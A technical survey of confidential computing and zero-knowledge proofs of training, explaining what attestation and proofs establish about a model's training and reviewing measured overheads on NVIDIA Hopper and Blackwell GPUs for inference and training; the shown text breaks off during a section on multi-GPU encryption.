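# Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs of training: overhead and demonstrated scale

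## What is measured when training is attested or proved

Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs of training both let an AI developer give outsiders evidence of how it trained a model. In confidential computing, a program runs inside hardware that isolates it from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement of what it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets an outsider check, by mathematics alone, that a model results from a stated training procedure on particular data, without revealing the model or the data. Both add overhead to training, though in very different amounts.

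A developer states that it trained a model with certain code, on a certain dataset, using a certain amount of computation. An outsider wants better evidence than the developer's word but cannot have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because they are a trade secret. The dataset is often a trade secret too.

Regulators are among those outsiders. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must then notify the European Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that a regulator compare two estimates of the number of operations, one based on the hardware's running time and the other on the size of the model and its data. The study concedes that honest estimates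 can differby a factor of two, and that the comparison would not expose fraud because the developer supplies the inputs to both. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) describes two hypothetical commercial cases, a company whose credit-approval model is accused of unfairness and one that has to show that it trained its model itself and did not steal it.

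### The training step and its arithmetic

Training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of data, which for a language model means a set of text fragments, or tokens. In the forward pass it sends the tokens through the model's layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and obtains predictions of the next token. A loss function condenses the errors into one number. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Last comes the update: an optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

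θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, gradient of the loss at θₜ on batch xₜ, ηₜ, sₜ),

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate (the size of the shift) and s for whatever the optimizer remembers from earlier steps. Evidence about a whole run has to pin down all of these, including the weights at the start and the order of the batches.

The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. For each token, the forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much. As *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, each layer has to compute two gradients, one for its own weights and one for its input, which the layer before it needs, and each takes about as much work as that layer's forward pass. That makes 4N, and 6N in total. The update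 adds only a few operations per weight per step, however many tokens the batch holds, so the estimate leaves it out. Over a training run on D tokens, then, the compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The European Commission (2025) uses this formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. In its example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP. If each step processed a million tokens (a batch size chosen here for round numbers), the run would have 3.3 million steps of about 2.3×10¹⁶ FLOP each.

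The estimate is meant for dense models, which use every weight on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so N should count only those active weights. The formula also ignores the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text. This omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP with 4.06×10²⁵ from a detailed count.

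### What a TEE and its attestation cover

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that runs a confidential program. *ExclaveFL* (2024) distinguishes TEEs by how much they enclose. Intel's older SGX protects a single process, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. In both cases, the hardware prevents the machine's administrator and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from reading or altering what is inside.

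Large-scale training happens mostly on GPUs, so a TEE that ends at the host processor would not cover most of the computation. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 GPU. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the host processor, so the TEE spans both chips.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software an isolated virtual machine loaded, which isolation alone does not allow. It works roughly as follows. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software being loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. The outsider sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a private key that stays in the chip. The outsider checks the signature against a certificate that leads back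 to the manufacturer, then compares the hash with that of the expected software.

The host processor and the GPU each produce a report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the outsider checks an Intel TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after both checks succeed. NVIDIA burns a separate private key into the fuses of every H100 and runs the certificate authority that certifies those keys. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service for a combined result, Intel's service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and issues no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable.

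The GPU's report provides little evidence about training. The fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on, and whether the measured state matches NVIDIA's reference values. No field concerns the training program, the dataset or the weights. The host processor's report provides more evidence because its hash covers the software in the virtual machine at launch, which can include the training program. This establishes that a known program started in a genuine TEE, but not which data the program read afterwards or which weights it wrote weeks later.

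So the attested program has to keep the record itself. It can hash the dataset as it reads it, run the training, hash the final weights, and sign both hashes with a key that exists only inside the TEE. *GOAT* (2020), an early design for checking training on a GPU, does almost exactly this. At the end of a run without detected violations, its TEE signs

SHA256( SHA256(weights) ‖ version number ‖ SHA256(dataset) ‖ client's public key ),

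where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins two strings. An outsider who has tied the signing key to the expected program, by attestation, can then conclude that this program turned that dataset into those weights. The same program could log the number of tokens it processed, and the formula 6 × N × D would turn the log into a compute figure. All of this presumes that somebody the outsider trusts has read the program's source code. The hardware will attest to a dishonest program as readily as to an honest one.

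Like GOAT, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) leaves the GPU outside the TEE. It addresses differentially private training, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any single record. A TEE on the host processor holds the random numbers, the weights and the optimizer's state, while an ordinary GPU computes the gradients. The TEE recomputes a random portion of the GPU's results to check them, so the evidence about the GPU's work is statistical. The running time includes this recomputation, which a confidential GPU would not need, so slowdowns for designs with and without a confidential GPU measure different things.

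### What a proof of training establishes

The cryptographic method starts with commitments, which are short values that each fix a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to data m, the developer picks a random string r and publishes c = Com(m; r). The commitment scheme has to be binding, so that nobody can later produce different data that fits c, and hiding, so that c reveals nothing about m. The random string is needed for hiding, because with a plain hash, an outsider who guessed the dataset could hash the guess and see whether it matched.

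A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about the committed data is true. Three properties define it. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Many systems also aim for succinctness, which means that the proof is much smaller than the computation and takes much less work to check than the computation took to run.

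Garg and colleagues write the learning algorithm as a function, model = C(data, rand), where rand is all the randomness the run uses, such as the order of the examples. The developer commits to the data and the randomness, runs the algorithm, commits to the resulting model and generates the proof. The verifier receives the two commitments, the proof and a public specification of the algorithm, which includes its architecture, number of steps, learning rate and batch size. An accepted proof establishes that the developer holds a dataset and a model that match the commitments, and that running the specified algorithm on that dataset with that randomness yields that model. The proof covers a version of the algorithm that the developer has converted into a provable form, normally by replacing floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Because the specification is public, the verifier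 can work out the amount of computation from it.

The statement is precise but narrow. It does not show that the committed dataset is what the developer says it is, since a developer could commit to doctored data and train on it faithfully. Garg and colleagues note that a verifier can ask for further proofs about the dataset, such as that it contains particular examples. The statement also does not show that the committed model is the one answering customers' queries, which takes a separate proof for each answer. Neither a proof nor an attestation of one run is evidence that the developer carried out no others.

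Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who can choose the random seed can bias the model while running every step correctly. Garg and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to let the verifier supply the randomness. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the final model is close to the mathematically best one, however the prover arrived at it. Their approach works only for convex problems, where the notion of a best solution is tractable, so it does not cover neural networks.

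Some systems with "proof of training" in the name prove something other than the training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished language model, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. *zkLLMPoT* states that its proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the proof would hold equally for weights copied from someone else. Such a proof may well be what an auditor needs, but its overhead is not the overhead of proving a training run.

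Attestation requires trust in the hardware and its manufacturer, because anyone who extracts a signing key from a chip, or a manufacturer willing to certify a false key, could attest to training that never took place. A proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two datasets that fit the same commitment, and doesn't require trust in the machine that produced it.

### The measures of cost

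The main measure for confidential computing is slowdown, a job's running time in confidential mode divided by its running time on the same machine with that mode off. A job that goes from 100 hours to 125 has a slowdown of 1.25, or 25% more time. Some benchmarks instead give the loss of throughput, the drop in work done per hour, which would be 20% for this job. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the gap between them widens as the slowdown grows.

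For proofs, the corresponding ratio is the prover overhead, which is the time it takes to prove a computation divided by the time it takes to run it. The two times often come from different machines, so the ratio can't be interpreted until both machines are named. For example, a hypothetical training step for a model with 10 million parameters on 100,000 tokens takes 6×10¹² FLOP. Suppose the proof takes 1,000 seconds. A CPU that sustains 6×10¹¹ FLOP per second runs the step in 10 seconds, so the overhead is 100. A GPU that is a hundred times faster runs it in 0.1 seconds, so the overhead of the same proof is 10,000.

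The reported overhead also depends on which arithmetic the baseline uses and which parts of the proof are counted. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 262,144 records. The training took about 1 second in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and about 11.5 seconds in the large whole-number arithmetic that their proof system requires. The part of the proof that depends on the model took 518 seconds, about 518 times as long as the floating-point training and 45 times as long as the whole-number training. Another part, which checks the data and can be reused for other models trained on them, took 3,690 seconds. Including it raises the ratios to roughly 4,200 and 370. The researchers defend both baselines, since the floating-point one captures the full overhead of a proof and the whole-number one isolates what their own technique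 adds.

The proving rate avoids the baseline problem. It is the number of FLOP in the original computation that the proof covers, divided by the prover's time in seconds. In the invented example it is 6×10⁹ FLOP per second, whichever machine would have run the training. Dividing a run's total compute by this rate gives a first estimate of the time needed to prove the whole run, if prover time grows in proportion to the work. The rate still depends on the prover's hardware, which has to be stated, and it must count only operations that the proof covers. If a proof covers only a forward pass, the right count is 2N per token, and using 6N would triple the apparent rate.

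Proof size is the amount of data the verifier has to receive, and verification time is how long the verifier takes to check it. Both can stay small even when the prover's work becomes enormous. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system in which neither depends on the number of training steps, although the prover has to do new work for every step. A proof that anyone can check in a fraction of a second may therefore take more computation to produce than any developer can supply.

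Memory can make a proof of training infeasible before running time does. Many proof systems must hold the whole record of the computation, including every intermediate value, in working memory at once. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model that ran out of memory at 2,000 data points, and they designed their own protocol to read the record from disk piece by piece. Overhead can be measured only for proofs that finish, so a measurement on a small model does not show whether the proof for a larger one would fit in memory.

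## How much confidential mode slows a single GPU

In confidential mode, a GPU runs the same training program on the same circuits. Nearly all the extra time comes from moving data between the GPU and the host processor, which now have to encrypt it, so the slowdown depends on how much data a job moves between them and how often. Published measurements on a single GPU range from no detectable loss of throughput to a loss of 88%.

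### The encrypted path to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine keeps its data in private memory, which the host processor encrypts with a key unique to that virtual machine. A GPU normally fetches data from main memory directly, but the processor bars outside devices from private memory. NVIDIA has published few details of how its system gets data to the GPU despite this restriction. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They instrumented the open parts of the driver, intercepted calls to the closed parts and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

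A training program copies a batch of data to the GPU by calling NVIDIA's CUDA library, and it makes the same call in confidential mode. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the library detects this mode and encrypts the batch on the CPU with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a tag for detecting alterations. The CPU writes the result to a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the GPU can access and the untrusted host can read. The copy engine, the GPU's unit for moving data, fetches the encrypted batch over PCIe, the link between the two chips. It then decrypts the batch, checks the tag and places the data in a protected region of the GPU's memory. Results return by the reverse path, with the copy engine encrypting and the CPU decrypting.

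The keys come from a handshake between the driver and the GPU at startup. Each encryption also uses a counter, which the CPU and the GPU start at the same number and increase by one after every transfer. If the host records a message and sends it again later, the counter no longer matches and the check fails. The counter also forces the CPU to encrypt data in exactly the order it sends it, which makes it hard to save time by encrypting in advance.

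The driver also sends control messages to the GPU over the link. Gu and colleagues found that it encrypts the content of these messages but leaves most of the accompanying metadata unencrypted. A malicious host could change the metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. The weakness matters for evidence about training because the developer, who has a motive to tamper, may also own the host.

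### Arithmetic, launches and host memory

In confidential mode, the H100 leaves data in its own memory unencrypted, so its arithmetic units read the data at the usual speed. The mode relies on blocking outside access to protect the data, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, confirmed this on a B300, a GPU of the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Large matrix multiplications ran at 1,574 trillion operations per second without confidential mode and 1,570 trillion with it. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.03 seconds without the mode and 7.04 with it. Both researchers work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. However, a test that mainly reads and writes GPU memory ran 9% slower in confidential mode. The 9% figure comes from a single run, and sources disagree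 about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. If the loss is real, it would affect the parts of training that do little arithmetic per byte read or written, such as the optimizer's update.

Kernel launches are a clearer source of delay. A kernel is a small program that the GPU runs, such as one matrix multiplication, and the CPU launches each kernel by sending a command. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by the vendor Confidential.ai, reports that a launch on a B200 took 3.5 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. A test program that imitated one step of text generation, with 181 launches, went from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, or 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded all its launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU submits with one command, it took 1.04 times as long with confidential mode as without. Without the graph, confidential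 mode added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per launch, so the 12 microseconds it added to an isolated launch is best read as a minimum.

The launch delay matters only when the GPU has to wait for it. The CPU usually queues launches ahead of time, so if each kernel runs for 200 microseconds, a CPU that needs 16 or even 35 microseconds per launch stays ahead. In the test program, the kernels ran for about 14 microseconds each, so the GPU kept running out of work. Training with large batches tends to have long kernels, while text generation has many short ones.

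Encrypting the host's memory also adds overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel CPUs. On a single processor, TDX added 3 to 7% overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine, and 5.5 to 10.7% compared with no virtual machine. On two processors, the overhead was 12 to 24%. The link between the processors encrypts its traffic, and TDX ignored the settings that normally keep data close to the processor using it. In a GPU job, these percentages apply only to the host's work, which is mostly preparing batches and issuing commands. They would slow training only if the GPU had to wait for the host.

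### Estimating the running time

For a job whose transfers do not overlap with its computation, these costs combine into a simple estimate of the running time:

T = G + n × d + M ÷ W.

G is the time the GPU spends computing, n is the number of launches, and d is the extra time the GPU has to wait per launch because of confidential mode. M is the amount of data moved between the host and the GPU, and W is the bandwidth of the encrypted path. Without confidential mode, d is zero and W is the ordinary bandwidth.

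How much encryption slows a training step depends on how much data the step moves. This example assumes one second of computation per step and a bandwidth of 50 GB/s without encryption and 4 GB/s with it, and it ignores launches. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the 4 GB/s as NVIDIA's figure for encryption on the CPU. A step that moves 0.1 GB takes 1.025 seconds instead of 1.002, an increase of 23 milliseconds that few people would notice. A step that moves 20 GB takes 6 seconds instead of 1.4, or about 4.3 times as long.

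Measured bandwidths change the size of the effect but not its shape:

| GPU and source | Ordinary GB/s | Encrypted GB/s | Added for 0.1 GB | Added for 20 GB | Slowdown of the 20 GB step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Tan and colleagues | 55.3 | 5.8 | 15 ms | 3.1 s | 3.3 |
| H200, Yin and Wang | 55.3 | 10.0 | 8 ms | 1.6 s | 2.2 |
| B300, Yin and Wang | 55.5 | 11.3 | 7 ms | 1.4 s | 2.0 |
| B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 51.6 | 3.5 | 27 ms | 5.3 s | 4.8 |

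The B200 row is doubtful. Elsewhere, the same benchmark lists about 10 GB/s for large copies on that GPU, which would put it close to the B300, with no explanation for the difference. The measured speed clearly depends on the design of the test. On the RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell GPU, Yin and Wang measured 11 to 12 GB/s with one test program and about 5 GB/s with another.

The ceiling of roughly 10 GB/s comes more from how NVIDIA's software organises the encryption than from the cipher. One CPU core can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, and the B200 benchmark found that the software uses only about one core per GPU at a time. Adding threads reduced throughput, from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Yin and Wang got higher throughput by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU. On the B300, several processes together reached 34 GB/s. Contexts are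 slow to create in confidential mode (eight take about five seconds), so a program has to open them once and keep them open.

Small copies take longer than their size suggests, because each one has a fixed setup time. On the H100, Tan and colleagues found that a call copying 32 bytes took 14.9 microseconds in confidential mode and 1.4 microseconds without it. On the B200, copies of 4 kilobytes ran at 0.13 GB/s, and copies of 64 megabytes at 9.6 GB/s. Yin and Wang put the setup time much higher, at about 330 microseconds, and found an average of 1.4 milliseconds for copies that first allocate a new buffer. For a program that makes thousands of small copies per step, the formula should also add the number of copies times the setup time.

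Confidential mode also prevents most of the overlap between copying and computing. Ordinarily, a program can start a copy and continue running during the transfer. On the H100, a call to copy 32 megabytes returned after 1.4 microseconds without confidential mode and after 5.3 milliseconds with it, because the CPU has to encrypt the data before the call returns. In the 20 GB example, the ordinary transfer takes 0.36 seconds and could happen entirely during the one second of computation. The step would then take 1 second without confidential mode and 4.4 seconds with it, so the slowdown on the H100 would be a factor of 4.4 rather than 3.3.

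### Inference on Hopper GPUs

Most measurements on one GPU concern inference, in which a trained model answers queries. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models with vLLM, a widely used program for serving them. This is another vendor's benchmark: most of the researchers worked for Phala, and io.net and the IOG Foundation funded it. They measured throughput for one query at a time and for as many queries at once as the GPU could handle. The throughput losses were as follows.

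| Model | H100, one query | H100, full batches | H200, one query | H200, full batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | none | none | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that typical queries lose less than 7%, and that the loss shrinks as models grow. In the time model, this happens because computation time grows faster than the time confidential mode adds. On the H100, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 7.6 milliseconds per token, and confidential mode adds about 0.56. The 14-billion-parameter model needs 14.3 milliseconds, and the mode adds 0.69. The percentages are higher on the H200 because its faster memory shortens the computation, but traffic with the host does not speed up to match.

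The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence than it looks. To fit it on one GPU, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each, and it produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100. That is 53 times slower than the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model has only about nine times as many parameters. When each token takes 0.4 seconds, almost any fixed delay would be negligible. A better-optimised server would probably lose a larger share of its speed to confidential mode.

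Larger batches, like larger models, reduce the overhead because the GPU does more arithmetic per launch and per copy. Longer sequences also add computation, but they had little effect here. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the H100, the overhead fell from 7.2% on texts of up to 100 tokens to 6.7% on texts of more than 500. The delay before the first token was affected most, rising by 19% for this model, from 24 to 29 milliseconds.

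Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, with some support from Intel, obtained similar figures on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. Llama 2 7B lost 4.4% to 7.5% of its throughput, and the loss was smaller with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on an H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a considerably larger slowdown on an H100 in Google's cloud. Under a steady stream of requests, confidential mode reduced Mistral-7B's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15%) and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 994 to 820 (17%). The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1% more running time. Qwen3 also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so a server sized from tests at low load would have too little capacity.

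Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters, so it does less computation per token than the other model, and the time model predicts a greater percentage loss for it. Wang and colleagues describe Qwen3 as the larger model, and by that measure its loss would contradict the trend that bigger models lose less. They did not profile the causes, so it remains unclear why both models lost more than similar models did in the other studies.

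### Inference on Blackwell GPUs

Confidential mode can take a larger percentage of performance with each GPU generation, because computation gets faster while the encrypted path hardly improves. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell GPUs and found a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. On the B300, dense models lost 13 to 14% and mixture-of-experts models lost 25 to 28%. A server with few requests lost only 1%, because its GPU was idle some of the time. Most of these figures come from single runs, which are enough to establish large effects but not differences of a few percentage points.

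*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost 34 to 39% of its speed in confidential mode with unmodified serving software. The slowdown comes from the CPU reading new tokens back from the GPU after every generation step. Normally, the GPU works on the next step during this read. In confidential mode, the read blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle until the read finishes.

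The fix is to move the blocked read to a separate thread. With this and related patches, the time per token on one B200 fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. A 72-billion-parameter model on the patched server lost less than 1% at every load tested. Across ten combinations of input and output length, its median loss was 1.2% and its largest was 6.5%.

Yin and Wang tried a simpler change on the B300 by not overlapping steps at all. Throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining loss at about 1%, but that is relative to an ordinary server that also ran without overlap. An ordinary server in its usual configuration produced 4,522 tokens per second, and the loss relative to that is 9%. Using a separate thread for the blocked read brought the loss to 8% at high load, but they did not have time to repeat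 this measurement.

The two vendors disagree about whether launches cause the slowdown. The B200 benchmark attributes one model's entire slowdown to about 185 launches per step, at 12 microseconds each. On the B300, Yin and Wang found no sign that launches contributed, and traced 1.54 of the 1.56 added seconds to 1,138 small copies that each allocated a new buffer. The serving software and the models differed, so both may be right about their own systems. In both cases, the delay comes from thousands of short interactions between the CPU and the GPU, and developers can remove much of it by rewriting software.

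### When the GPU's memory is too small

Rewriting helps less when a job has to move large amounts of data. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, and programs that need more keep part of their data on the host and swap it in as needed. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, a language model with 132 GB of weights, on one H100. Confidential mode reduced its throughput by 82.8 to 88.2%, making it 5.8 to 8.5 times slower. Encrypted transfers on their machine were 9.5 times slower than ordinary ones, and the job slowed down by nearly that factor, as expected when transfers take up nearly all of the running time.

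Models that fit in memory can have the same problem. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in a key-value cache, and a busy server may have to move some of this cache to the host. When this happened with OPT-30B, whose weights take up 60 GB, confidential mode reduced performance by 33 to 53%. Confidential mode also slows the swapping of whole models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 alternated between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so the mode reduced it by 31 to 41%.

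PipeLLM, built by Tan and colleagues, overlaps encryption with the GPU's computation to hide the delay. It tracks the order in which a program swaps its data, predicts which block the GPU will need next and encrypts that block early on other CPU cores. This prediction is usually easy because a model's layers always run in the same order. Predicting the counter value that the transfer will carry is harder. If the predicted value is too high, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy transfers until the counter catches up. If it is too low, PipeLLM has to discard the encrypted block and encrypt the data again. PipeLLM also write-protects the original data, so that any change triggers a fault and it never sends an outdated copy.

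With PipeLLM, the loss fell below 19.6% for all the models tested, and to 5–14% for OPT-30B's cache. Some loss remains because copies through the staging buffer reached at most 40 GB/s, even when encryption no longer delayed them.

A standard called TDISP would let a confidential virtual machine exchange data with a GPU directly, without the staging buffer, because dedicated circuits would encrypt the link. The B200 system did not yet support it. Tan and colleagues doubt whether those circuits could keep up on a server where two CPUs feed eight GPUs.

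### What carries over to training

Tan and colleagues came closest to directly measuring how much confidential mode slows language-model training on one GPU. They fine-tuned two models on an H100 using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 36.2% for OPT-30B and 14.0% for OPT-13B, so the same work took 1.57 and 1.16 times as long. They chose batches large enough to force swapping, so these figures describe only fine-tuning under memory pressure.

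PipeLLM reduced these losses too, but LoRA suits it unusually well because the frozen weights never change, so the CPU can encrypt them at any time. Pipelining would probably help less in full training, which changes every weight at every step, because the CPU can't encrypt the new values until the optimizer has computed them.

Lee and colleagues trained image and language models on a confidential H100, mainly to validate an emulator for several GPUs. They identify the CPU's encryption of training data as the bottleneck with a single GPU. In their emulation of two GPUs, this encryption took 8.6% of the running time for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 6.2% for the larger ResNet-101. These shares are a poor guide to a single real GPU. They are raised by the emulator's slow CPU encryption, at only 1.8 GB/s, and lowered by the encrypted traffic between GPUs, which adds to the total running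 time.

Image classifiers are also demanding. ResNet-50 trained on 1,024 images at a time, which is about 154 MB per step at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours. Transferring this takes 26 milliseconds at the H100's measured 5.8 GB/s. A batch of a million text tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, is only 4 MB and transfers in less than a millisecond.

Chrapek and colleagues write that transfers between the host and the GPU are minimal in inference but large in language-model training. The size of training transfers depends on where the program keeps the model's state. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and the optimizer's memory. An 80 GB GPU can therefore hold the state of a model with at most 5 billion parameters, and fewer once it also stores intermediate results.

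For a model with 2 billion parameters, which fits in the GPU's memory, the formula for training compute gives 6×10¹⁴ FLOP for a step on 50,000 tokens. That takes 1.5 seconds on a GPU that sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The batch is only 0.2 MB, so copying it to the GPU takes negligible time. If the step has 5,000 kernel launches (an assumed number) and the GPU waits an extra 20 microseconds for each, confidential mode adds 0.1 seconds, or 7%. However, the kernels would average 300 microseconds, which is long enough for the CPU to queue launches before the GPU needs them, so the added time should be close to zero. Saving a checkpoint means copying 32 GB of state to the host, which takes about 5 seconds longer in confidential mode. Doing this once an hour adds 0.14% to the training time.

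A model with 13 billion parameters does not fit in the GPU's memory, since its training state takes up 208 GB. One common solution is to keep the optimizer's part of that state on the host. Every step then sends 26 GB of gradients to the host and brings 26 GB of updated weights back, which takes 8.9 seconds on the H100's encrypted path and 0.9 seconds on the ordinary one. With 20,000 tokens per step, the GPU computes for 3.9 seconds, and confidential mode slows the step by a factor of 2.6, before counting any lost overlap between transfers and computation. With 200,000 tokens, the GPU computes for 39 seconds while the transfers stay the same size, and the slowdown drops to a factor of 1.2.

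Inference figures are therefore an unreliable guide to how much confidential mode slows training. Text generation interrupts the GPU every few milliseconds to read back tokens. A training step that fits on the GPU has no such interruptions, so the losses of 4 to 9% in most of the Hopper studies probably overstate its slowdown. They understate the slowdown for training that keeps its state on the host. Developers of large models usually avoid keeping state on the host by spreading it over many GPUs, which replaces most host traffic with traffic between GPUs.

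## How much confidential mode slows training on many GPUs

GPUs that share a training run exchange data at every step. A benchmark on one GPU includes none of this traffic, so it can't show how much confidential mode slows a large run. The slowdown depends mostly on whether hardware or software encrypts the traffic. On a server whose GPUs have dedicated encryption circuits, training took 11 to 24% longer in confidential mode. In an emulation that encrypted the traffic in software, one model took 82 times as long to train.

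### What the GPUs exchange

The traffic between GPUs depends on how the developer divides the work. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs must combine their gradients before each update to keep the copies identical. Fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by splitting the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs. Each GPU then has to collect the weights it lacks before computing a layer, and afterwards the GPUs add up their gradients and divide the result among themselves.

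Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs have to combine these partial activations before the next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism causes less traffic, because each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers and passes activations only to the GPU with the next block. Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, which places the experts on different GPUs and sends each token's data to its experts and back.

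Large runs combine several of these methods. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server because it needs the fastest links, and use data or pipeline parallelism between servers.

### The cost of one all-reduce

The operation that combines gradients is called an all-reduce. It starts with different numbers on each GPU and ends with their sum on every GPU. In the common ring version, g GPUs form a ring and each cuts its gradients into g equal chunks. At the first step, every GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on at the next step. After g − 1 steps, each GPU holds the finished sum of one chunk. The finished chunks then travel around the ring for another g − 1 steps until every GPU has all of them. If the gradients have size S, each step moves S ÷ g, so each GPU sends

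2 × (g − 1) ÷ g × S.

A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of gradients at two bytes each. To exchange them among eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 × 14 = 24.5 GB. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, nominally carries 450 GB/s in each direction on an H100, so the exchange takes about 54 milliseconds. If the GPUs could reach one another only through the host CPU, the exchange would run at 4 GB/s, NVIDIA's figure for encryption on the CPU, and take 6.1 seconds.

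Adding GPUs to the ring only slightly increases how much data each GPU sends. With 72 GPUs, each sends 27.6 GB, 13% more than with eight. But the number of steps grows from 14 to 142, which matters if every step has a fixed delay.

GPUs can exchange some gradients while still computing others, because the backward pass produces the last layers' gradients first. Suppose each GPU processes 16,000 tokens per step and sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Each step then needs 1.7 seconds of computation, including 1.1 seconds for the backward pass. Almost all of a 54-millisecond exchange can overlap with the backward pass. If the exchange takes six seconds, most of it happens after the backward pass ends, and the step takes at least 6.7 seconds, about four times as long as with the shorter exchange.

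Larger batches reduce the relative slowdown because they lengthen the computation and leave the gradients the same size. They help less with tensor parallelism, where a larger batch means more activations to exchange and the next operation usually has to wait for the exchange to finish.

### An emulation with encryption in software

Lee and colleagues emulated data-parallel training on several confidential GPUs because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for it. For each transfer between GPUs, a program on the sending GPU encrypted the data with AES-GCM and computed an authentication tag, and a program on the receiving GPU decrypted the data and checked the tag. Under their threat model, only the inside of the CPU and GPU packages is trusted, so every link between chips needs this protection.

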